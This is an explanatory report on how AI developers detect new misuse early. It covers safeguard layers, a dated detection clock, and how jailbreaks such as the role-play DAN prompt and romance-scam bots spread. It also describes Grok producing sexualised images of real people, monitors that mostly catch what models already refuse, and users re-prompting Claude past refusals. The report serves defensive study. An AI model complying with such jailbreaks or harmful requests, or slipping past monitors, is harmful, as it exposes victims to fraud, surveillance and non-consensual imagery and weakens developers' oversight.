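# How AI developers can detect new forms of misuse early

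## What early detection is and how to measure it

Early detection of AI misuse means that a model's developer discovers a new harmful way of using the model before many people adopt it. A misuse pattern is any recurring harmful use, such as running fake dating profiles with a chatbot, and a threat actor is a person or group that misuses a model deliberately and persistently. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases that the company, which makes the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They range from Russian espionage and data extortion to fake dating apps and a phone-surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service.

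Most of this work concerns hosted models. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers or a cloud partner's, and customers send it prompts and receive answers over the internet. The developer can therefore study how people use the model, change its safeguards at short notice and cut off customers. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) loses these abilities for the published copy, because anyone can run it on their own computer.

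### The layers around a hosted model

Developers first protect against misuse during training, when they use feedback from people or other AI systems to teach the model to decline harmful requests. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), this training is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Most jailbreaks unlock one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests.

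Classifiers are smaller automated systems that run alongside the model, label requests or answers as harmful or harmless, and can block them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company built the classifiers for its model Claude Opus 4. Staff first sorted uses of the model into three categories: prohibited, possibly legitimate but related to the danger in question, and plainly permissible. They then generated artificial examples of each and trained language models on them. At first, these classifiers covered only biological weapons. A classifier built this way covers only the categories its developers define. For the hacking classifiers on its 2026 model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists fraud and scams as out of scope, though separate classifiers handle some of the items on that list.

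Developers also act against accounts. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the usual process for ChatGPT. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained reviewers read it in context. If they find a serious violation, the company disables the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. This process starts only after something is flagged, and a ban can come too late to have much effect. In the Malian case, Anthropic banned a subscriber who had used Claude to build a platform for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards, but the ban did not affect the finished platform, which ran on local machines with a different model.

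Later review of logs is the slowest layer of detection but in some ways the best at recognising misuse. Because no user is waiting for an answer, a developer can run heavier analysis than a real-time classifier allows, though the review comes too late to stop the answer. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one technique, hierarchical summarisation, in which software summarises individual interactions and then examines the summaries together for signs of misuse across an account. Human reviewers read far fewer interactions than software does. In its child-safety work, OpenAI brings in human experts only when a classifier has flagged potential abuse, so the experts don't see abuse that the classifier misses.

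All four layers depend on what the developer already knows. Training and classifiers need examples, bans need a flag, and much log review starts from a flag. Repairs also depend on known attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company tested its September 2026 model, GPT-6 Astra, against jailbreaks from previous testing periods. Such tests guard against old attacks coming back. When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can have a language model generate many variants and train a classifier on them. Anthropic found that this sharply cuts the success of similar attacks but helps less against dissimilar ones.

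Stacking layers ("defence in depth") only partly achieves its aim of having one layer catch what another lets through. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that all seven monitors in the main test caught the requests a model refused more often than the ones it answered, where monitors are most needed. The difference ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 6.4.

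### Unknown patterns, and patterns that need no bypass

To detect a known pattern of misuse, a developer looks for more activity that matches a description or examples it already has. Discovering an unknown pattern means noticing activity that nobody has a label for yet. This is much harder, and experience suggests that developers are bad at predicting which labels they will need. OpenAI wrote in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it first built its rules and detection around risks it expected, such as misleading political content written with its language model GPT-3 and malware written with its code-generating model Codex. It went on to stop hundreds of actors, many of whom were doing other things, such as producing spam for dubious medical products or racist role-play.

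New forms of misuse also differ in whether they bypass safeguards. Some threat actors want an answer that the safeguards withhold, and need a jailbreak or at least some persistence to get it. Others ask for things the model gives freely and put them to harmful use. Anthropic's surveillance cases include both. Claude refused to produce a weekly report for a user whom Anthropic linked to China's security apparatus, but the user then re-prompted it into writing guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". In an Iranian case, Anthropic found that Claude had refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but had complied with many requests to build the surveillance software. Those requests involved ordinary programming, such as writing a browser extension, so there was no safeguard to bypass.

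The difference matters for early detection because the two leave different traces, and a developer that looks only for jailbreaks will miss many harmful uses that don't need one. Someone who discovers a jailbreak can report it, sell it or post it, and the developer can test whether it works. A harmful use that needs no jailbreak may consist entirely of requests that look innocent one at a time, so the harm shows only when somebody sees the purpose, or sees a few thousand of the requests together. Fraud is often like this. A warm message to a stranger on a dating site looks harmless until you learn that the same account is sending it under forty names.

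### The detection clock

Developers need dates to tell whether a warning came early. Public health agencies have faced the same problem with outbreaks, and their method carries over fairly well. In *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) worked with officials in five countries to date four milestones in 41 outbreaks and other health events: emergence, detection, notification of the responsible authority, and completion of the early response. The target allows seven days for detection, one for notification and seven for completing the early response. The median times were 6, 0 and 8 days, but only 11 of the 41 events met all three targets, and the slowest detection took 157 days. Timing each stage separately also let officials see where delays arose. Detection delays arose mostly in clinics and communities, most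 often because health workers did not suspect the disease. Notification delays arose most often in district or state offices.

Measuring how quickly AI misuse is detected requires five dates, because when a method spreads from its inventors to other people matters as much as when it first appears. The right-hand column below shows an invented case.

| Date | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
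| First use | Someone first uses the pattern to cause harm, or tries to | Day 0: a fraud ring has a model pose as landlords |
| First sharing | The method first reaches people outside the group that devised it | Day 12: a member sells it in a chat group |
| First warning | A sign of the pattern first reaches the developer, by any route | Day 20: a firm that watches the group for the developer forwards the post |
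| Confirmation | Staff establish that the pattern is real and works | Day 24: investigators find matching accounts |
| Working countermeasure | A change to the safeguards demonstrably stops the pattern | Day 33: a new classifier passes its tests and goes live |

The detection delay, from first use to first warning, is 20 days here, and 8 of those fall after the sale. The confirmation delay is 4 days and the repair delay 9. Lead time is the time between the first warning and the pattern's wide use, so it needs one more date, and the developer has to fix a threshold for it in advance. (The 7-1-7 method does the same for diseases that are always present, where an outbreak begins at a predetermined rise above the normal number of cases.) Say the threshold is 100 unrelated accounts, and that the landlord fraud would have crossed it on day 41 had nobody stepped in. The lead time is then 21 days.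 The countermeasure is in time if

lead time > confirmation delay + repair delay,

and 21 is more than 13, so the developer wins with 8 days to spare. Had the first warning been a victim's complaint on day 35, the lead time would have been 6 days. The same staff working at the same speed would have finished on day 48, a week after the fraud became common.

A developer can measure lead time only when a countermeasure fails and the misuse becomes widespread. When a countermeasure succeeds, the developer has to estimate when wide use would have begun.

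A developer that knows how long its repairs take can also use the inequality to work out how much warning it needs. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) makes this part of a formal argument that a model is safe to offer. The paper's hypothetical developer promises to correct any growing risk within one month of noticing it, so it must show that the risk will stay below its limit for at least the next month. The paper calls the one-month figure an arbitrary placeholder. Anthropic aims to repair its actual classifiers within "days to weeks", depending on the severity of the threat.

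Developers can easily record two of the dates in ways that make their response look faster than it was. The 7-1-7 method counts an event as detected on the day any source or system first records it. The first warning should be dated just as strictly, from the day a report arrives, even if nobody reads it for a week. The fifth date should be the day a countermeasure works, supported by a figure such as the share of attempts it blocks. For example, after a dispute in June 2026 over a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

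The dates also don't have to fall in the order of the table. An outside tester may report a jailbreak before any threat actor has used it, so the first warning comes before the first use. But reading public forums cannot produce a warning before the first sharing.

### Three yardsticks

The first thing to measure about any source of warnings is timeliness, mainly through lead time. Computer security has long tracked a similar measure, dwell time, which is the number of days an intruder spends in a network before anyone notices. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on the security firm's investigations in 2025, put the global median at 14 days, up from 11. Such medians should be read with care because they combine intrusions by criminals who want immediate impact with intrusions by spies who want to stay hidden as long as possible. A single figure for all AI misuse would similarly combine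 jailbreaks with frauds that develop slowly.

Coverage is the share of all misuse patterns in circulation that a source can reveal. Timeliness figures are incomplete without it, because a pattern that nobody notices has no dates and is left out of every average. (The 41 health events have the same flaw, since they include only recorded outbreaks.) Nobody has a list of all the patterns in circulation, so coverage can only be estimated. One rough check is to count how many of the patterns found by one source were missed by the others. Guidelines for evaluating disease surveillance from the CDC, the US public health agency, pair the equivalent measure, sensitivity, with predictive value positive, the share of alarms that turn out to be real. Both measures are useful because a developer can nearly always raise coverage by flagging more activity, but doing so also produces more false positives,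 meaning harmless activity flagged as misuse.

False positives involve ordinary users' conversations, so a source should also be judged by its effect on privacy, meaning how much of what those users write or do the developer must keep, analyse or read. This has no natural unit, but one can ask what the developer stores, for how long, and who may look at it. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a June 2026 policy that covers only its most capable models, the company began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days, even for business customers with zero data retention, an arrangement under which it had kept none. By default no employee can read the material, and a small group of approved reviewers may do so only by a controlled route, for example after an automated flag. Anthropic's reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Deleting the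 logs also limits how well the time to detection can be measured, because investigators cannot date a first use that predates the remaining logs unless a system flagged it at the time.

The drawbacks of early detection depend heavily on its design. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a system that looks for misuse in data stored on cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Until the system is ready, Anthropic is restoring zero data retention on two models for eligible customers.

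### Where warnings come from and who receives them

Developers have five main sources of warnings. Abuse telemetry is evidence of misuse from a developer's own services, including content, account and payment data. Community monitoring means reading the forums, chat groups and marketplaces where people trade methods. Anthropic contracts out part of this work to firms that look for jailbreaks and leaked credentials. Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders for reporting flaws under set rules. Trusted testers are chosen outsiders with special access to a model. They include government bodies, which Anthropic values for their expertise in national security. Academic researchers find flaws during their own studies, and many practise coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it before publishing it.

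Different teams within a developer receive these warnings. The best-documented case is Anthropic, whose Safeguards team combines specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the threat intelligence staff take leads from detection tools, the enforcement team, outside partners and open sources. They work out what the actor did and, where they can, who it was, then ban the accounts and pass what they learned to the people who improve the classifiers. Automated safeguards and these investigators found all 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse in the year to March 2026. For jailbreak reports, Anthropic said in June 2026 that it was setting up a team to watch the main submission channels around the clock, and promised to provide technical staff to work with government testers.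 An academic paper has no obvious recipient, and probably reaches whichever researchers build the safeguard it criticises.

This division of labour adds delay. In the invented case, threat intelligence receives the chat-group post, enforcement staff and data scientists handle the data containing the matching accounts, and the people who train classifiers make the repair. Passing the case between these teams takes up some of the 13 days between warning and countermeasure.

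## How jailbreaks and fraud methods spread online

A developer's time to act depends mostly on how fast a method spreads from the people who devise it to people who only copy it. A jailbreak typically starts when one person privately tries prompts until one works. A group then refines the prompt, someone posts it publicly, and sellers eventually package it as a service for customers who may never see the prompt. Many methods skip a stage or die out before reaching the last one.

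Jailbreakers tend to discover techniques on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram, according to a study by Open Measures, an organisation that tracks threat actors across online platforms. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* summarises the study. Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the study, also sees X as a place for promotion, because posts there often link to Discord and other places where people work on new techniques. He calls this view of X "more a subjective interpretation than a data one".

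The time people spend testing a jailbreak in private gives a developer little extra time to respond. *State of Jailbreaks*, by Davies (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, but that every system could still be jailbroken. Seven hours is a real obstacle for an amateur, but it adds little to a process measured in days. Outsiders can't see this stage because it leaves traces only in the developer's own usage data.

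Sales are easier to see because sellers have to advertise. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a UK-based seller who used Claude to write ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and who apparently could not have written it unaided. The seller first advertised on a dark-web forum on 17 January 2025, and Anthropic published the case in August. Anthropic is the only source for Claude's role, and it did not report when it first noticed the seller.

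### The JailbreakHub study of 2023

The most detailed record of how jailbreaks spread is now three years old. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes JailbreakHub, a collection of 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023, including 1,405 jailbreaks. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets.

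The researchers sorted the jailbreaks into 131 "communities", or clusters of similarly worded prompts. They counted the single-character changes needed to turn one prompt into another, linked prompts that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to find the clusters. About nine in ten clusters were small. A typical small cluster reached two sources, involved two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 largest reached seven sources on average, involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suspect that the largest clusters spread further and lasted longer because their prompts worked better, which led people to share them and write variants.

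Most people who shared jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared one, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most productive of these shared 36 jailbreaks across three Discord servers in 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models.

In the study, jailbreaks generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites 23 days later on average. The earliest large cluster, built around a role-play prompt called DAN, first appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and its variants began to appear on other forums and Discord channels on 9 February. A developer that read Reddit and Discord every day would have had about three weeks before a typical jailbreak reached the websites.

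Discord groups could keep a method to themselves for much longer. One cluster that began there took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. In the comments, the researchers found members explicitly asking one another not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. A developer that read only public sites would have received its first warning of this cluster more than three months after the group began sharing the method. The date a method appears in public is therefore a poor guide to when it was first shared.

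By the end of the study, the usual order had begun to break down. From September 2023, websites supplied more than 75% of new jailbreaks. On sites such as FlowGPT, users offered a jailbreak and a model together as a service, while the older communities did more of the promotion. Two of the large clusters appeared only on FlowGPT, with no earlier community stage visible in the data and therefore no 23-day head start.

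In 2023 developers seem to have had plenty of warning about jailbreaks and to have made little use of it. Five prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of these stayed online for over 240 days. Jailbreaks from the large clusters had an average success rate of 69% on the March version of GPT-3.5, 67% on the June version and 10% on the November version. These tests used fixed versions for software developers, so the results may not match what ordinary ChatGPT users experienced. The November version was still vulnerable to small changes of wording, which raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to as much as 86%.

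### Blind spots in the record

JailbreakHub covers only places its builders could find and mostly prompts that users had labelled. The team picked Reddit forums by how often posts mentioned ChatGPT. For Discord, it searched a public directory for servers associated with ChatGPT, inspected the 20 largest and kept six that had channels for collecting prompts. Telegram, 4chan, the dark-web forums and small private servers are missing. Within each source, the team mostly relied on tags such as "Jailbreak" and on a standard format for sharing prompts, then checked the results by hand. This method would probably have missed a jailbreak described in ordinary conversation.

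The accuracy of the labels is also disputed. Three of the study's labellers classified a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly. But Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, called the collection's labels inaccurate and relabelled the jailbreaks by hand before using them.

The first appearance of a prompt in the collection is only the first one the team saw, so every lag could be longer or shorter than reported. Posts are also a weak guide to use, because a prompt can sit on a website for 240 days with hardly anyone trying it, while a group of twenty people uses another one daily.

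### Newer measurements

To measure how quickly new jailbreaks make a detector less effective, Piet and colleagues trained one on a month of jailbreaks and harmless requests, then tested it on data from the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. When they retrained the detector every week on its own labels, with no new human work, it kept up with the new jailbreaks. They concluded that universal jailbreaks change slowly enough for such updates to work, though the method fails on attacks that look completely new. The paper is from 2025, but its data run from February to December 2023, and the researchers simulated part of the spread by sampling prompts in proportion to users' votes on a jailbreak website.

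Evidence from chat logs also suggests that jailbreak methods change slowly. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) compared the complexity of users' messages in specialised jailbreak communities and on general chat platforms, and found mostly negligible or small differences. Over time, the complexity of users' messages stayed level while the models' answers became less toxic. If that holds generally, most jailbreakers reuse and adapt what they find, and a developer has weeks or months to deal with variants of a known method.

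Developers may have far less time after a new model's release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web*, a Russian-speaking user of a dark-web forum claimed the next day to have extracted and bypassed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it. The user shared a demonstration and the complete jailbreak file. This is one security company's account of one user's claim, and ZeroFox does not report that anyone tested the file. Bypassing a system prompt also doesn't defeat separate classifiers. As of 16 June, ZeroFox had found no offers of a Fable 5 jailbreak on Telegram, though it had found offers for older Claude models. Jailbreaks may therefore be posted publicly within a day of a model's release but take longer to go on sale, though a single case can't establish that.

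Old methods still circulate. Bitsight, another security company, watched jailbreak activity from July 2025 to July 2026 and found it on forums, in code repositories, in Telegram channels and in direct messages. Stevens reports in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* that some prompts from 2023 were still on offer, including one in a forum advertisement active since that year. She also describes users moving from single prompts to repeatable procedures that rewrite a request, retry it and try it on several models. This too is one company's account, and it gives no figures for how many people do any of this.

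Forum talk may overstate the importance of jailbreaks to criminals. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. It found much interest in generative AI but little disruption so far, and most adopters used mainstream products rather than special criminal tools. The main effects were in areas that were already highly automated, such as manipulating search rankings, running social media bots and some forms of romance scam. Unlike the security companies, Hughes, Collier and Thomas have no monitoring service to sell, so I would give their picture of overall adoption more weight. However, their paper provides less evidence on how quickly methods spread, and none of these newer works measures how long a jailbreak takes to move between platforms,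 as JailbreakHub did.

### Sexualised image edits with Grok

A misuse pattern can also spread without a private stage. Users of the social network X can call on Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, in public threads. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out that making a sexualised fake of a real person used to take four steps: finding a tool, obtaining a photograph, generating the image in private and distributing it somewhere else. On X, a single public reply accomplished all four. Onlookers could also see from each request how to make their own, so the method was shared the first time it was used.

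In late December 2025, X added a button that let anyone edit any image on the site with Grok. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reproduces complaints from 24 and 25 December about consent in general, including one warning that the lack of an opt-out could lead to unauthorised edits and misuse. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) used data from an analytics company to count 311,762 Grok images in the nine days up to 30 December, a much lower rate than in the period that followed.

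On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. That day, the detection company Copyleaks counted roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it observed, according to the online publication Indicator. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

By 2 January, an outside researcher could already describe the pattern from public data. For *Grok Unleashed*, a study for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok had generated between 25 December and 1 January and classified them with a commercial AI model. Just over half showed people in minimal clothing, mostly women, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The requests had come from 8,500 users. AI Forensics published the results on 5 January in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized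 Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

By 3 January, Grok's account had publicly acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" that "we" were urgently fixing, according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026), which also reported many complaints on X. A chatbot's post is weak evidence of what the company's staff knew. On 6 January, X's head of product wrote that a four-day surge in traffic had brought record engagement. He didn't mention the images, but his statement is better evidence that staff were watching usage figures. The next day, Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a researcher's count of about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour over a single day that week.

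X first acted on 8 January, when it let only paying users generate images through Grok's replies, which sharply reduced the number of images. The next day, Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that Grok's separate app still generated pictures for people without a subscription. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reported that critics called the limit "insulting" and "not effective". On 14 January, X announced a block on using Grok to undress real people in images. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) covered the announcement the following day. That afternoon, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still change images through the edit button. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis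 but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

xAI arguably had reason to expect trouble before the button went live, since it had added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August 2025, according to TechSpot, and websites for undressing people in photographs already existed. If the complaints of 24 December count as the first warning, the company took 15 days to impose any limit and 21 to announce the block. If wide use means 100 unrelated accounts, as in the invented landlord fraud, the misuse had almost certainly reached that threshold by 1 January, judging by the 8,500 users in the AI Forensics sample. Counting from 24 December, the lead time was then eight days at most. If the first real warning was the surge on 31 December, there was almost no lead time, and only preparation before the launch could have prevented wide use. xAI did not answer reporters' questions, so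 it is not known when its staff first noticed the misuse.

The public dates are about as firm as such dates get, because several outsiders recorded the same events independently. Estimates of the harm are less certain. Conger and colleagues estimated that there were 1.8 million sexualised images of women, or 41% of the total. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, classified a random sample of 20,000 images and extrapolated to just over three million sexualised images, including some 23,000 of children. It counted images of men and children as well as women, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Neither figure measures how many of the people pictured had consented. Outside researchers also need access to the platform to count images. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh writes that X blocked research into the problem by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch.

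Grok continued to produce sexualised images of apparently real people after the January measures. Fontana and colleagues sampled public conversations with Grok from 19 February to 27 March 2026 and examined about 50,000 in which it had generated an image. In 1,526 of them, roughly 3%, a user had asked for such an image and Grok had complied. That percentage can't be compared with the January estimates to measure a decline, because the researchers counted only explicit requests that Grok had fulfilled. The cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth of the cases. Many users asked for small changes to clothing or pose that each looked innocent in isolation.

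### Romance-scam chat as a service

Fraud methods spread less visibly than jailbreaks because scammers have no reason to publish their results. In a romance-baiting scam, also called pig butchering, criminals build a relationship with a victim over weeks or months, then persuade the victim to invest in a fake cryptocurrency scheme. The work is mostly chatting, often in a language the scammer speaks badly, and a chatbot does this well without a jailbreak.

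Romance scammers were using chatbots to write messages by the summer of 2023. The security company Sophos described a case, reported to it by a victim, in which scammers made contact through a language-exchange app and then moved the conversation to a private messenger. Its account is headed "As a language model, I don't have feelings", the kind of chatbot sentence that a careless scammer might paste into a conversation. Market Realist's *CryptoRom Scammers Deploy ChatGPT To Lure Online Targets Romantically* (2023) covered such scams by 4 August, so the method was first used no later than that date, and presumably earlier.

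Eighteen months later, organised groups were using the method. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (February 2025) describes ChatGPT accounts, apparently in Cambodia, that translated and wrote short messages in Japanese, Chinese and English. OpenAI banned the accounts. Meta had found related activity on its own platform, apparently from a newly built scam compound, which gives the case some independent support. It is hard to say whether these groups copied the method, because pasting a chatbot's answers into a conversation is an obvious idea that several groups could have had independently.

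By June 2025, a Telegram channel was selling "Hello GPT", a program that could take over a scammer's conversations on WhatsApp, Tinder and a dozen other services. The investigator Gary Warner had been watching the channel. *How ChatGPT Helps Scammers Execute Killer Fraud Schemes*, a post on the fraud blog FrankonFraud, reports his findings, including that the advertisements addressed "scam bosses". Warner's team is the only source for this account.

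A second service, Super-AI, is better documented. FrankonFraud's slide deck *Super-AI Scammers ChatGPT* (June 2025) describes it as a Telegram bot that wrote flattering messages, translated them, answered victims' questions and swapped faces in photographs. It was billed as running on Claude and ChatGPT, and FrankonFraud's *How Super-AI Has Become Scammers ChatGPT* adds that it was free. Anyone who joined the channel could read all the scammers' requests, so a developer that looked there would have had warning of the misuse.

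Anthropic's August 2025 Threat Intelligence Report says the company followed a lead from an independent researcher to a Telegram bot that advertised Claude as its "high EQ model" (EQ refers to emotional intelligence). The report links to FrankonFraud's post on Super-AI, so the bot is apparently the same service. The report came out about two months after the slides, but it does not date the lead or any action against the bot, so the actual delay could have been much shorter.

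The bot's size is uncertain. The slides give 81,000 members, another FrankonFraud post gives 131,000, and Anthropic counts more than 10,000 monthly users. The figures may describe different things, since people can join a channel and never use it. Even the lowest is far above any sensible threshold for wide use, so the lead time had almost certainly run out by the time Anthropic received the tip. The method took about 22 months from the first documented case to become a service on this scale. That seems long compared with the week or so that Grok's developer had, but nobody has published when the bot opened, and newcomers needed no skill to join once it did.

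When an operator sells a fraud method as a bot service, scammers' requests reach the model through the operator's account, which makes individual scammers harder for the developer to see. Banning one of them has no effect. If the developer bans the operator, the bot may move to another account or another company's model.

Scammers' use of AI continued to spread in 2025 and 2026. FrankonFraud (2025) summarised research by a team from Ben Gurion University and other institutions in which scammers reported using AI in their daily work in late 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described further scam operations. In one, recounted in TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Criminals*, scammers ran a fake luxury dating service and moved their targets to Telegram, where small paid "tasks" led to larger payments. Later that year, Anthropic found a network that had built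 dating apps around the same kind of chat.

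## Searching usage data for misuse nobody has defined yet

Before a jailbreak reaches Discord or a fraud method goes on sale on Telegram, the developer's logs may be the only place where anyone outside the group behind it could notice it. Abuse telemetry can therefore, in principle, provide earlier warning than community monitoring. But the logs consist almost entirely of harmless conversations, and no one has written down what to look for when a misuse pattern is new.

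### Why trained classifiers miss new patterns

A classifier scores each request or answer, and the system flags or blocks those that score above a threshold the developer chooses. The score mostly reflects how closely the text resembles the training examples. As threats change, staff can redefine the harmful categories and generate new training data, a process that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains for the first version of Anthropic's system. They can do this only for threats they already know about.

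How much a classifier misses depends on how unfamiliar the new attack is. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on every type of jailbreak but one, tested it on the missing type, and repeated this for five types. The classifier missed at most 4% of the jailbreaks in each of the four types that involved role-play or claims of special privileges, and 8% of appeals to ethics, the type least like the others. The exact percentages are uncertain because the jailbreaks came mostly from one collection, JailbreakHub, and the researchers used software to sort most of them into types.

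Detectors do much worse on less familiar attacks. Piet and colleagues' detector kept up with gradual change when they retrained it every week. They also tested it on two kinds of automatically generated attack that were absent from their data. Among the prompts that drew harmful answers, it caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

Their alternative, active monitoring, tests what a prompt does and ignores what it looks like. It starts from conversations in which a moderation tool has labelled the model's answer harmful. A language model then separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request in the prompt, and the system combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each from a different category. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system reports a jailbreak. This caught 51% and 79% of the same unfamiliar attacks. It also flagged about 1% of harmless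 prompts, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert analysts, not to retrain classifiers automatically. Because it needs a harmful answer to start from, it could find a new jailbreak but not a chatbot that writes affectionate messages for a romance scammer.

### Clues in failed attempts

A classifier that misses a new pattern can still produce useful clues, such as near misses, which are scores just below the threshold. When Piet and colleagues left a detector unchanged, its confidence on the hardest jailbreaks fell gradually over months. Many new jailbreaks would therefore probably score just under the threshold before later variants dropped far below it, and an analyst who regularly read a sample of near misses could find them. Near misses can't replace the rest of the data, though. When the researchers retrained the detector on only the half of each week's data it was least sure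 about, it caught 97.8% of jailbreaks, slightly fewer than a detector they never retrained (98.0%).

Refusals are also informative, because someone developing a jailbreak will typically reword a refused request and try again. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for near-duplicates of requests the system has already denied, and for sudden shifts in what a user is after, such as a move from harmless questions to running code or reaching sensitive data. Both signals can have innocent explanations. A novelist may reword a refused scene several times, and programmers routinely go from general questions to running code.

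Karne found that monitors catch refused requests more often than answered ones. This is discouraging for blocking misuse but useful for finding it, because the failed attempts that get flagged often come before one that works. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a visual tool for this kind of search, *JailbreakHunter*, reasoning that malicious users often keep working jailbreaks private, so developers have to look for them in large sets of conversations.

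All these clues depend on the model or a classifier objecting to something, which may never happen to a fraud ring.

### How Clio groups conversations

To find harmful uses that trigger no objection, a developer has to examine what large numbers of people are doing. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built for this. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Software adds simpler facts, such as the number of turns.
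2. A second model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts them into a preset number of clusters, often thousands.
3. A language model reads a sample from each cluster, writes a title and a summary, and arranges the clusters under broader headings.
4. Analysts explore the clusters on a map, which they can colour by growth rate, for example, or by classifier scores.
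5. If a cluster looks suspicious, a small number of authorised staff read the conversations behind it.

The questions in the first step largely determine what the system can find. In the invented landlord fraud from earlier, if the question is about the task, the system describes the ring's conversations as "write replies to prospective tenants" and groups them with those of honest letting agents. Asking how the user writes prompts may instead put forty accounts with the same elaborate instructions in a cluster of their own.

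When Clio is used for research, it discards small clusters of chats to protect privacy. The version that *CLIOPATRA* (2026) attacked to extract private information discarded clusters of fewer than 50 chats. For safety work, Anthropic keeps the small clusters, and staff can also trace results back to individual accounts.

Clio revealed several patterns that could not be seen in single conversations. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinated and removed them. In a second case, many accounts used an identical complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. A third case led to accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Several of these operations used formats that a simple search for matching text would have missed.

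Anthropic also ran Clio when it thought unexpected uses were more likely, such as after it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer in October 2024. Before the 2024 US elections, staff used Claude to select conversations about American politics, then ran Clio on them. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaign work that Anthropic's rules prohibit, such as writing campaign material.

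These cases show that clustering can find misuse without a label. Tamkin and colleagues give no dates for when each operation began or when Clio revealed it, so we can't tell from these cases how early clustering finds misuse.

Clio can also reveal gaps in existing classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of it that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71). Where they differed, the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes. They also flagged harmless material, including CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

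### How far to trust the clusters

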